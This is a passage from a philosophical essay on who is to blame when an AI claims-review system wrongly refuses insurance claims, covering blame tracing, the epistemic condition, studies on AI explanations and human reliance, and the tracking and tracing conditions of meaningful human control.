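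Quality-of-will theorists, by contrast, hold that blame is a response to a lack of concern for other people, so a person can deserve it without believing that they did anything wrong. William FitzPatrick describes Mr Potter, a businessman who thinks that his ruthless methods are "permissibly aggressive". A head of claims might think the same about refusing doubtful claims and paying only the people who complain. Rosen would excuse the head of claims if their moral ignorance was not their fault. FitzPatrick would blame them if they had fair chances to learn better and missed those chances through arrogance or laziness. A quality-of-will theorist would blame them simply for treating the policyholders' interests as unimportant.

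Most supporters of the quality-of-will view hold that a person must be aware of the facts to be blameworthy. A reviewer who does not know that a claim is valid shows no contempt for the family by refusing it. Since AI errors mostly mislead people about facts, the view will usually lead to the same conclusion as its rivals in these cases.

Miller objects that the view is unfair because it would equally blame a person who deliberately cultivated a vile belief and one who acquired it through covert brain manipulation. He proposes that someone is to blame only if they could reasonably have been expected to avoid the wrong, and that the quality of their will then affects how much blame they deserve. This suits accountable posts well, because an employer can give a manager the facts but cannot make the manager care, and a manager who cares will still miss the error without the facts.

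### Taking someone's word for it

A head of claims cannot check the model themselves, so they have to rely on other people. Miller's example of Tamias shows when such reliance is blameless. Tamias keeps the books for a shipping company that, unknown to him, traffics people. If nothing in the books hints at it, he has an excuse. If he notices suspicious entries, wonders about smuggling and decides not to look further, he is plausibly to blame, because his ignorance is partly his own doing.

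Baum and colleagues argue similarly that Herbert was not at fault for being unaware of his hiring system's bias, because a trustworthy body had accredited the system and he was justified in believing it was unbiased. By the same reasoning, the head of claims may rely on a validation report, within limits. The report has to cover the kinds of claims that the system actually decides, because a test on storm damage shows little about burst pipes. The head must also have read its account of the model's weaknesses. The report no longer excuses the head once there is evidence against it, such as a run of successful appeals. If the model-risk manager wrote the report, the C for "consulted" on the chart is useful because the head can show that they asked for advice and followed it.

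A vendor's assurance is weaker because the vendor has a product to sell and may never have seen the insurer's claims, even if it isn't lying like Dorfman's chemist. Dorfman's case also shows that a poorly supported belief that one is doing harm can be enough for blame, while an equally poorly supported belief that all is well is a poor excuse.

The system's own explanation is the least independent source, because it comes from the system that the approver is supposed to check. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) also warns that people may see a system that gives reasons as itself blameworthy, which could obscure the responsibility of the humans involved. Still, an explanation can give the approver something to check, which is the use Baum and colleagues have in mind.

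### Reasons and error rates

Baum and colleagues argue that an approver often needs to know why the system made its recommendation, even if it is generally accurate. In a fuller version of their example, Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has excellent grades, relevant experience and a useful foreign language. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with exactly these strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without knowing the system's reasons, Herbert cannot tell which, so they think any choice he makes is arbitrary. Because he does not know whether he would wrong April by rejecting her or harm the company by keeping her in, he is not directly responsible for doing either.

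Baum and colleagues argue that the system's unexplained recommendation undermines Herbert's responsibility when he disagrees with it and his own reasons are not conclusive. Herbert may usually agree with the system, but they reply that in those cases the recommendation is pointless because it changes nothing.

Another reply is that the named person could rely on the system's track record. Baum and colleagues concede that this sometimes helps, but note that the person and the system may have equally good records. They add that a record is hard to establish for a task like hiring, where nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. A record is easier to establish for claims, because an independent assessor can decide a sample of them again.

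Suppose the insurer has done this and found that the system is wrong on one claim in ten, and that a reviewer working alone is wrong on one in five. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 78 of the reviewer's 300 files. The system will be right on 54 of these and the reviewer on 24, so a reviewer who always defers to the system when they disagree has a reason to do so. On the 222 files where they agree, both will be wrong on only six, so the reviewer can spend more time on the 78 where they disagree. This comparison works only if the reviewer forms an opinion before seeing the system's recommendation.

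But a reviewer who always defers confirms all 30 of the system's errors, including the 24 in files they had judged correctly themselves. The error rate gives them good reason to trust the system in general, but it doesn't let them tell those 24 files from the other 54. For that they would need information specific to the file, such as the system's reasons. They could also ask a colleague. So could Herbert, and it is too quick to excuse him if he knew that such systems may have hidden faults and never asked anyone.

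The head of claims, by contrast, decides whether to use the system at all. If the reviewers always defer, an error rate of one in ten means about 120 wrong decisions a day. Someone who approves the system knowing that figure has foreseen the type of harm. They may still have acted rightly and not be to blame, because reviewers working alone would have got 240 wrong.

An average error rate can also hide serious faults. A system with an overall error rate of one in ten could be wrong on every burst pipe claim, if those make up one claim in twenty and it gets one in nineteen of the rest wrong. So a known error rate may be enough for the head of claims, but only if the insurer breaks it down by type of claim and type of claimant. Even that may not reveal every bias because, as Baum and colleagues note, developers often have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation.

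### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even if an approver needs the system's reasons, recent experiments suggest that seeing them often does not help people catch more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made participants follow the advice more, whether or not it was correct. Their decisions became more accurate, as one would expect when the advice is usually right, but they did not become better at telling good advice from bad. Some participants also saw what the system had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. When the two conclusions matched, people followed the advice more, although a match was no sign in this experiment that the advice was correct. When the conclusions conflicted,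 people decided much as they did without seeing them. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI help improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a smaller study whose participants knew that the AI's past accuracy was about 76%. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 33.67% of the time after seeing its prediction, and just as often when they also saw an explanation. Evidently, neither knowing the error rate nor seeing the explanations enabled them to find most of the errors.

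Explanations that argue against the answer as well as for it may do better. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too difficult for most of them to solve, along with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation.

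| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as those who saw none. This does not quite support the paper's conclusion that displayed reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. One-sided arguments increased the acceptance of wrong answers, and two-sided ones reduced it. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of four or seven points could easily be chance.

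Another of their findings is more troubling for the idea that an approver should have the system's reasons. Participants rated the one-sided arguments most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83%, against 56.5% for its full reasoning), although a different model had written those arguments afterwards. People may therefore feel that they have the system's reasons when they have only a plausible case for its answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar mismatch among 50 participants, who preferred reasoning laid out as a plan or a set of sub-problems but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning.

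The effect also depends on the reader. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice and then saw the AI's suggestion. With text explanations, participants with no AI experience switched to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with experience. Experienced participants switched to a wrong suggestion most often when the explanation was a bar chart, at 59.0%. An insurer that tests its explanations on its data scientists may learn little about how the explanations will affect claims reviewers.

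In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that drew on relevant passages from the evidence and showed how these supported the verdict did not increase people's reliance on wrong advice compared with no explanation. This modest result fits research that Mishra and colleagues cite, in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could verify a claim themselves than on whether they had an explanation.

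Most of these studies tested members of the public on unfamiliar tasks, and a trained reviewer may do better. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who said they already knew the answer to a problem, those who saw no explanation judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time, at least as well as any group that saw one. A claims reviewer can sometimes be in that position. If the explanation is that the plumber's report describes a slow leak, which the policy excludes, a reviewer with enough time for the file can check this by reading the report. But the file contains nothing that would let the reviewer check an explanation that the claim resembles others the insurer refused.

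## When an earlier choice makes up for missing control or knowledge

People sometimes lack control or knowledge because of something they did earlier. A reviewer may be unable to check the system's reasons because they missed the training on how to do it, and a head of claims may not know about a fault because they cancelled an audit. It would be odd if such carelessness excused them.

*The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) describes Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. His reflexes are so poor that he cannot avoid the pedestrian, but he is still to blame because he controlled how much he drank and knew, or should have known, what alcohol does to drivers. Blame tracing means basing blame for a later act or harm on an earlier choice like Dan's, when the person met both the control condition and the epistemic condition for that choice. *More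 Trouble with Tracing* (Shabo, 2014) compares a driver whose iced tea someone has secretly spiked. That driver also chose to drink the tea but could not have foreseen its effect, so there is no earlier choice on which to base the blame.

Some philosophers think blame tracing is unnecessary. *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer, 2016) responds to Matt King and Andrew Khoury. King argues that recklessness or negligence fully explains why people like Dan are to blame. On Khoury's view, as Shabo explains it, people are not to blame for consequences at all, so a drunk driver who gets home safely is as much to blame as one who kills somebody. Two managers who skip the same audit would likewise be equally to blame, even if only one of them had a faulty system. This is a useful reminder, because organisations tend to investigate only the manager whose system went wrong. But a family that has lost its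 home has a complaint against that manager that it doesn't have against the other, and blame tracing explains why.

### Choices that cause ignorance

A benighting act, in the philosopher Holly Smith's term, is an act or omission that leaves someone ignorant, so that they later do wrong without realising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy returns to the example of John, who mistakes the treadmill's button for a light switch and breaks Mary's arm. Suppose he works at the gym and threw away the instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign saying what the button does. Either could be a benighting act, but only if it caused his mistake. If the booklet did not mention the button, John's failure to read it is irrelevant to Mary's injury.

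Wilful ignorance is a special case. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe quotes Thomas Aquinas on the difference between people who do not bother to learn what they ought to know and people who want not to know, either to have an excuse or to keep the knowledge from holding them back. A head of claims is negligent if they skip an audit because the week is busy, but wilfully ignorant if they skip it because they suspect it would find something that would force them to suspend the system.

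### The regress argument

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that people are to blame for their ignorance much less often than most of us think. The argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, has four premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. A person is to blame for ignorance only if it comes from a benighting act for which they are to blame. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so the blame has to rest on something they did.
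3. A person is to blame for any act, including a benighting act, only if they consciously believed at the time that it was wrong, all things considered. Otherwise they acted out of ignorance too, and the first premise applies again.
4. The same rules apply to ignorance of right and wrong as to ignorance of facts.

Suppose the head of claims does not know that the system refuses every claim for a burst pipe, but would have known if they had not skipped an audit. They are to blame for their ignorance only if they are to blame for skipping the audit. If they skipped it because they thought audits were a formality, they are to blame for skipping it only if they are to blame for thinking so. If they thought so because they had never read the company's audit policy, the next question is whether they knew they ought to read it. The search for the source of blame can end only at a choice the person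 made while believing it to be wrong, which philosophers call an akratic choice. Zimmerman thinks ignorant wrongdoing rarely begins with one, and Rosen adds that it is very hard to tell whether a particular case did. If they are right, most people who do harm out of ignorance are blameless.

Most philosophers reject this conclusion, but they disagree about which premise is false. The easiest to doubt is the one that requires a conscious belief that the act is wrong overall. In the encyclopedia's example, Susan's libertarian friends tell her that she has no duty to pay taxes. Their arguments don't really convince her, but she persuades herself that they are right because she wants to fit in. If she then doesn't pay, she seems to act against a belief that she still holds, though not consciously. Philip Robichaud weakens the requirement in another way, holding that it is enough to believe there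 are good reasons against an act, even if they are not decisive. A head of claims who skipped an audit while thinking "I ought to do this, but I could justify leaving it" would be to blame on Robichaud's view but perhaps not on Zimmerman's.

William FitzPatrick accepts that blame for a wrong done in ignorance depends on blame for the ignorance, but denies that the act that caused the ignorance must have been done knowingly. He thinks it is enough that the ignorance comes from a vice such as arrogance or laziness, as Mr Potter's does. Neil Levy replies that Mr Potter does not see these as vices. From his own point of view, he therefore has no reason to do better, and it is unreasonable to expect him to. Capacitarians go further than FitzPatrick and deny that blame for the wrong depends on blame for the ignorance.

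The regress argument is weaker against people in accountable posts than against people in general. Someone who grew up among people with cruel values may never have had occasion to question those values. But an employer can tell a head of claims in writing to audit the system every quarter, and a manager who has agreed will seldom skip an audit without some sense that they shouldn't. Zimmerman and Rosen can explain blame for wilful ignorance even more easily, because a person who avoids an audit for fear of the result usually knows what they are doing.

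### Whether the earlier choice could have foreseen the harm

Tracing blame to an earlier choice faces a different problem when the person knew what they were choosing but not where it would lead. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many cases where people naturally trace blame this way do not meet the knowledge condition. He concludes that philosophers must give up tracing, refine the knowledge condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

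Vargas's best-known example is Jeff the Jerk. Jeff makes himself insensitive as a teenager, grows up to be a middle manager, and is gratuitously rude when he tells long-serving employees that they have lost their jobs. Vargas stipulates that Jeff cannot now help being insensitive, so the blame has to come from the earlier choice. But no fifteen-year-old would foresee that he might one day lay people off.

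Fischer and Tognazzini reply that whether the young Jeff could have foreseen the harm depends on how one describes it. One could say that Jeff fires these particular employees on this day in this manner, that he fires some employees somewhere in a despicable way, or that he treats some people poorly because of his jerky character. A teenager could hardly foresee the first two, but he could foresee that he would treat some people poorly, and Fischer and Tognazzini think this is enough. Similarly, Dan did not know which pedestrian he would hit. Vargas had considered a version in which the young Jeff thinks of himself as becoming cool, but Fischer and Tognazzini answer that he should still have expected to treat people badly.

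Sometimes the better reply is to look for a different earlier choice. In another of Vargas's cases, Paulina takes her two-year-old son to a park in Florida, sees an alligator moving towards him, and freezes in fear until it is too late. Years earlier she could have had therapy for her fear of reptiles, but she had no plans to have children then. Fischer and Tognazzini agree that blame cannot rest on her decision not to have therapy. If she is to blame at all, they say, it is because she took a small child to Florida without finding out about the wildlife.

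Timpe agrees with both replies but thinks they need a better account of the epistemic condition behind them. On his account, the person must have reasonably believed, though not necessarily consciously, that the earlier choice might lead to the later wrong, or must have been at fault for not believing this. The worse the harm, the less likely it has to be. Alvin juggles watches borrowed from strangers at a station, and Bertha juggles glass vials of mustard gas. They are equally likely to drop something, but Bertha ought to think harder about the risk. By the same reasoning, a small chance that a system will leave families homeless deserves more of a manager's attention than a larger chance that it will delay payments for broken windows. Timpe admits he has no full theory of when ignorance is a person's own fault, and that his account would be circular if that theory relied on tracing. He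 suggests asking whether most people in similar circumstances would have known.

Timpe also follows Aquinas in denying an excuse to people who would have done the same thing if they had known. In one example, Tamler plans to murder an enemy and goes into the woods to practise his archery. He shoots at what he takes to be a deer, but it is his enemy. Timpe holds that Tamler's ignorance does not excuse him, because he would have shot anyway. This is close to Frankfurt's idea that a fact is a poor excuse if it made no difference to what someone did. But Timpe's view seems to go too far. Tamler deserves blame for wanting to commit murder, but on this occasion he thought he was shooting a deer. The rule would also be dangerous in an investigation, because investigators would be guessing what a manager would have done with information the manager never had.

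Shabo thinks that describing the harm broadly helps only when the person made a definite choice, as Jeff did. His counterexample is Greg the Greedy, who changes schools in seventh grade and copies the sneering manner of his popular classmates without deciding to. As an adult, he can no longer take seriously the interests of people he considers beneath him. When his bosses ask him to propose job cuts, he proposes more than they expected in the hope of a slightly larger bonus. Shabo goes through twelve moments in Greg's life and finds none at which Greg should have foreseen this outcome. Yet Greg seems blameworthy, because he kept ignoring reasons to treat people better. As a compromise, Shabo suggests that when a harm results from one pivotal choice, such as starting to drink without a plan for getting home, the person is responsible only if they could have foreseen it. This may not be necessary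 when someone has gradually shaped their own character.

### The choices behind the refused claim

Suppose the insurer's head of claims took the job in January, approved the AI system in April, raised the reviewers' quota over the summer and skipped an audit in September. In December, the system recommends refusing a family's claim for a burst pipe, and a reviewer confirms the refusal. The head of claims could have foreseen different things when making each of these choices.

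In January, they could foresee that they would answer for many decisions they would never see and that some of these would be wrong. This is about as broad as the description of Jeff treating some people poorly. But Jeff set out to make himself worse, whereas there is nothing wrong with accepting a job in which mistakes will happen. Blame for those mistakes can rest on accepting the job only if accepting it was wrong, for example because the person knew they would have no time to supervise the system.

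What the head of claims could foresee in April depends on whether the validation report covered burst pipes, a common kind of home claim. If it did, and showed that the system was accurate on them, they have a good excuse, at least for the sign-off.

A reviewer with 200 files in an eight-hour day has 144 seconds for each, and a reviewer with 300 has 96. Anyone can foresee, without knowing anything about AI, that reviewers will read fewer plumbers' reports under the higher quota. If the quota rises by ten files a week for ten weeks, no single increase takes more than seven seconds from each file. The head of claims can still compare the latest quota with the original one at any time, so Shabo's compromise isn't needed here, even though the change may look like Greg's gradual decline. The compromise better suits a manager who, over the years, gets so used to complaints that they stop noticing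 them.

A manager who skips an audit can foresee that faults may go unnoticed, since finding faults is what audits are for. Responsibility also depends on whether this audit would have made a difference. At the error rates in the earlier example, a random sample of 200 claims would contain about ten burst-pipe claims, all wrongly decided, and about ten errors scattered among the other 190. An auditor would very probably have noticed the pattern, so the head of claims is ignorant of the fault because they skipped the audit.

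The case is different if the fault is new. Suppose the model that the head of claims signed off in April handled burst pipes well, but in October the vendor replaced it with one that misreads plumbers' reports. The April sign-off is then no longer a reason to blame the head of claims, and an auditor in September would have found nothing wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a driver may not be responsible for a crash if someone else has tampered with the brakes or drugged his tea. An update that nobody mentions to the head of claims has much the same effect, even if the vendor meant well.

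The head of claims may still be to blame for other reasons. If the vendor announced the update and the head of claims let the new model run without a test, they made a new choice in October and could foresee the risk then. If they knew in April that the contract allowed updates without notice, they could foresee that the model deciding claims in December might not be the one the insurer had tested. The decision to raise the quota also contributed to the family's loss, whichever model was running, if a reviewer with 144 seconds would have caught the error that a reviewer with 96 seconds missed.

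### Other people's earlier choices

A named person also depends on choices that others made before that person arrived, and Jeroen van den Hoven has argued that this gives the named person a duty to check. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a pilot must find out before a flight, or have somebody find out for him, whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but did not, and the system then prevents him from avoiding a collision, he may be to blame for it.

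The pilot cannot inspect everything and must rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that if he lacks control or knowledge through no fault of his own, responsibility may trace back to these people instead. They add that designers must not make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult. Tracing here concerns who is to blame for an earlier failure, whereas the tracing condition of meaningful human control requires somebody to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it.

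Someone about to become head of claims could ask who sets the quota, whether the vendor must announce updates, and whether they can suspend the system without a colleague's signature. If they do not ask, they have a weaker excuse later. If they ask and the company misleads them, the blame belongs with whoever misled them. It seems unfair to demand as much from a reviewer, who may be in no position to question the vendor's contract or turn down the job.

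Someone higher up may also have created the bad choice that a person faces. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a case in which a captain threatens to shoot all his prisoners unless Jim chooses one for the captain to shoot. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that responsibility for the death traces back to the captain. Reviewers are in a much milder version of Jim's position when an executive sets a quota they can meet only by skimming the files, and sacks anyone who misses it.

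Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, bases responsibility on the act of starting the system. He imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. One day the robots find that a part is missing and build a modified car that nobody intended. Calderonio argues that the robots have not decided anything, because they can only carry out a process that a person has started. He concedes that holding the person entirely responsible for the result may be too much. But he argues that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person can be to blame, because the commander could have chosen not to launch it and could foresee that it might make errors.

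This is a good reason not to blame the machine, but a poor guide to which person to blame. The first reviewer to log in each morning may start the insurer's system without having had a say in whether to use it. And "it might make errors" is an even broader description than "Jeff treats some people poorly". If foreseeing that were enough for blame, anyone who started a machine would be to blame for whatever it did.

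In the doctoral thesis *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) also thinks that starting something is not enough to make a person responsible for its results. Someone who organises a cricket match, for example, is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. Porter bases responsibility on delegation instead. People who delegate a task authorise something else to act for them, so the results are attributable to them as if they had acted themselves, even if they could not control or foresee those results. Porter finds such decisions at three levels: users hand over the task, regulators approve the system for it, and developers set the limits within which it works.

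In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta's self-driving car is slow to detect a child because trees cast shadows on the road. It prompts her to take over too late for her to do so, and it hits the child. On Porter's account, the injury is attributable to Jacinta, the regulators and the developers, which means only that they are open to moral appraisal for it. They are also blameworthy if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the car did not morally justify the risk to other people.

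Calderonio objects to the idea of delegating to a machine because a delegate normally has to accept the task, and a program cannot refuse. Porter's account does not seem to depend on acceptance, since it requires only that the system take over the function of making decisions, which it may do mindlessly. The more important limit is that being open to appraisal is close to what Duff means by having to answer, which falls short of being to blame. Delegation is a good reason to demand an explanation from the head of claims, but whether they are to blame depends on what risks they accepted in deciding to delegate, and for what purpose.

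On Porter's account, the refusals that followed the October update are attributable to the vendor's engineers, because they changed the limits within which the model worked, although the role chart gives the vendor no letter. It is less clear whether those refusals are still attributable to the head of claims, who delegated the task to a different model.

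## Tracking and tracing: the conditions of meaningful human control

Blame tracing works backwards from a harm through one person's earlier choices. People who design, buy or regulate automated systems also need a standard they can apply before any harm occurs, and to a whole arrangement of people and machines. The best-known such standard came from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has launched them.

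Critics of autonomous weapons argued that robots cannot tell civilians from combatants as the law of war requires, that a machine should never decide whether a person lives, and that it may be impossible to hold anybody responsible when such a weapon kills the wrong people. The campaign group Article 36 turned these worries into a demand for "meaningful human control", meaning that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. Diplomats soon took up the phrase, and the International Committee of the Red Cross was still urging states to preserve such control in November 2026 (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). It was much less clear what the phrase required of engineers or lawmakers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their 2018 paper because nobody had a detailed theory of meaningful human control.

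### From guidance control to two conditions

Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control requires that a person's decision process respond to reasons and be the person's own. They had in mind a process inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from this account but widen the process to include the software, equipment and other people that a decision passes through, because they think tools can be part of how people think and act. In their version, responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition and ownership becomes the tracing condition.

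A system meets the tracking condition if it is "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between a person and the result. Its behaviour must also change if the facts change in a morally relevant way or if the relevant people's reasons change. A system that fails this condition is like a person acting from a phobia, whose mind causes the behaviour without rationally controlling it.

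The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you leave a Wimbledon final to make coffee. When you come back, the screen shows Federer serving for the match, and you switch off, sure that he has won. In fact rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Later the real match resumed and he won that too. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know that he was champion. On Nozick's account, a person knows that something is the case only if four conditions hold:

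1. It is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. If it were not true, the person would not believe it.
4. If it were true, the person would believe it.

Your belief about Federer fails the third condition, because you would have believed he had won even if he had lost. The last two conditions are about what would happen in other circumstances, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply them to machines. A weapon's sensors would have to register children at a target if any were present, and register none if there were none.

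Their clearest example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new photographs without a mistake, but by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not. To track the animals, the classifier would have to label a wolf correctly, still do so if the wolf stood on grass, and not label a husky in the snow as a wolf. It met only the first requirement. Testing it on more photographs like these would not have exposed the fault.

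The insurer's model could go wrong in the same way. Suppose most past claims mentioning a pipe concerned slow leaks, which the policy excludes. The model might learn to recommend refusing any claim that mentions a pipe, and it would look accurate until someone claimed for a burst pipe. To find out whether the model tracks the relevant fact, the insurer would have to change that fact alone, for example by editing the plumber's report to describe a sudden burst instead of a slow leak, and see whether the recommendation changes.

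Tracking need not be perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow systems that work with probabilities, and think the required reliability depends on the setting, so a care robot should be more sensitive to signs of distress than a shop robot. They point out that people can also improve tracking without changing the machine. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control on a road that keeps cyclists away from it. Similarly, the insurer could send every burst-pipe claim to a person.

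The tracing condition concerns people. At least one human who helps to design or use the system must meet both of these requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame or otherwise react to them because of those effects and the role they hold.

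The words "in a position to understand" weaken the condition because they don't require actual understanding. A head of claims who has a clear validation report but hasn't read it seems to be in a position to understand the model. This fits the capacitarian idea that people can be to blame for what they could have known, but it does little for a family whose claim nobody checked. The two requirements also don't include the power to intervene. A head of claims could understand the system and accept responsibility for it without being able to suspend it, and so meet the tracing condition without having the control that blame requires.

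### When understanding and ownership come apart

Suppose an army uses an autonomous weapon whose programmers know its limits well. They do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they have too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate what it can do.

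| | Understands the weapon's limits | Accepts responsibility for its use |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Yes | No |
| Commanders | No | Yes |

The army as a whole has both kinds of understanding, but no single person in it does, so nobody meets the tracing condition. This can happen without anyone lying or intending to misuse the weapon. The programmers see the danger but think it is someone else's business, while the commanders don't see it but would act if they did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore think tracing should ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as identify someone to blame afterwards.

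The same split occurs on ordinary roads. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes a carmaker that knows the limits of its driving system and of the people who use it, but shifts responsibility to drivers through its terms and conditions. The driver knows she is responsible but badly overestimates the car or her own ability to take over in time.

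Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the army's case is arguably a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the conditions of blame. But somebody may meet them. If the programmers knew how little training the commanders had, they could have warned the commanders, and if a commander turned down the training, blame might trace back to that choice. When nobody meets the tracing condition, blame is likely to be hard to place, but somebody may still deserve it.

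Role charts make this split easy to miss because they show who will answer for a task but not who understands it. Suppose the insurer's model-risk manager suspects that the model misreads plumbers' reports but sees the job as only giving advice. The head of claims expects to answer for wrong refusals but believes the model is excellent. The chart looks correct, with an A for the head of claims and a C for the model-risk manager, but neither meets the tracing condition, which requires one person to both understand the model and accept responsibility for its use. The insurer can teach the head of claims what the model-risk manager knows, or give the A to somebody who already knows it.

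Mecacci and Santoni de Sio loosen this requirement slightly, since they would accept the same person or group of persons. A group may be enough if its members share what they know. But calling the head of claims and the model-risk manager a group does not help if they never discuss the model's errors, and if they discuss them every week, the head of claims will soon meet the condition alone.

A rule that makes someone responsible for a weapon does not ensure that they understand it. The military lawyer Roorda argued that existing NATO targeting procedures would keep autonomous weapons under sufficient control, even with no human operator at the moment of attack. Roorda reasoned that a commander who followed the procedures would use the weapon only where it behaved as intended, and one who ignored them would clearly be to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not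 require a person close to each attack, but doubt that commanders could do what the procedures demand. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to weigh before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in the place of attack, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether staff could switch it off at once, and how well its operators are trained.

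*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) applies the tracing condition to civilian systems. In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing with a human driver on board killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Kozlovski says that arbitrarily designating the test driver or a software engineer as responsible would not satisfy the tracing condition. The person must have suitable training, and the system must make it technically feasible for them to act on their responsibility. The second requirement adds the power to act, which the original wording of the tracing condition leaves out.

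### Near and distant reasons

It is hard to tell whether a system tracks a person's reasons, because people act for many reasons at once. A driver may turn right to leave the motorway, to get home, to be in bed early, and to do well at work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank such reasons by how closely they bear on what the machine does. An intention to brake is a near reason, simple and close in time to the act. A plan to get home safely is more distant and affects the car only through many nearer intentions. Traffic laws and a society's values are more distant still, so a car may have to track the reasons of people other than its occupants.

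Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to analyse a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise, killing the Tesla's driver. The company said he had not been monitoring the car properly, although the car had warned him several times to take the wheel. The car tracked his near reasons well, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car could not respond to that once he had stopped paying attention. It could have done so if it had been designed to slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he did not react to the warnings. They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control.

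The insurer's software might likewise carry out every reviewer's choice, paying the claim on Overrule and refusing it on Confirm. It would then track the reviewers' near reasons perfectly. But the insurer also has a more distant reason, its promise to pay the claims its policies cover, and a desk that refuses every claim for a burst pipe does not track that reason.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest two rules for a car whose passengers have conflicting reasons. The car should respond to a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one, and it should respond to the nearest of the reasons that remain. In one example, Lucy insists on driving herself through thick fog. The car lets her, but it swerves around a wreck she has not seen, because she also wants to get home safely. In another, a tired driver tries to pass the same wreck without helping. The car pulls over, calls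 the emergency services and tells him to get out and offer help, because the law on rescue is more distant than his wish to go home.

Many readers will see the second story as a good reason not to buy the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating such vehicles, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. So the scale can order reasons, but somebody still has to decide which should take priority.

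### Whose reasons should count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons a system tracks be human. These reasons may be those of its operator, its designers or the legislators who regulate it. One objection is the case of a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. The weapon does what she wants, and she understands both its limits and her own responsibility, so on their account it is under meaningful human control.

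They accept this result, replying that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable, and that the commander is plainly culpable. This seems right about blame. A head of claims who knows that the system refuses valid claims, and keeps it because few families appeal, is easy to blame. But the reply is less satisfactory as an account of tracking, which was supposed to concern moral reasons.

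Veluwenkamp (2022) proposes a solution that distinguishes the reasons that move people from the reasons they really have. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and does not want to get wet, that is her motivating reason. If the day is going to be dry, she has no normative reason to take it, because no fact counts in favour of doing so. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons, because the tracking condition comes from a theory designed to explain cases such as addiction. Drug addicts act on their motives, so if they lack control, it is because they cannot act on the normative reasons they have to stop. On this version, the unlawful commander's weapon fails the tracking condition because it does not respond to the reasons against the attack, but the commander still meets the tracing condition and is still to blame.

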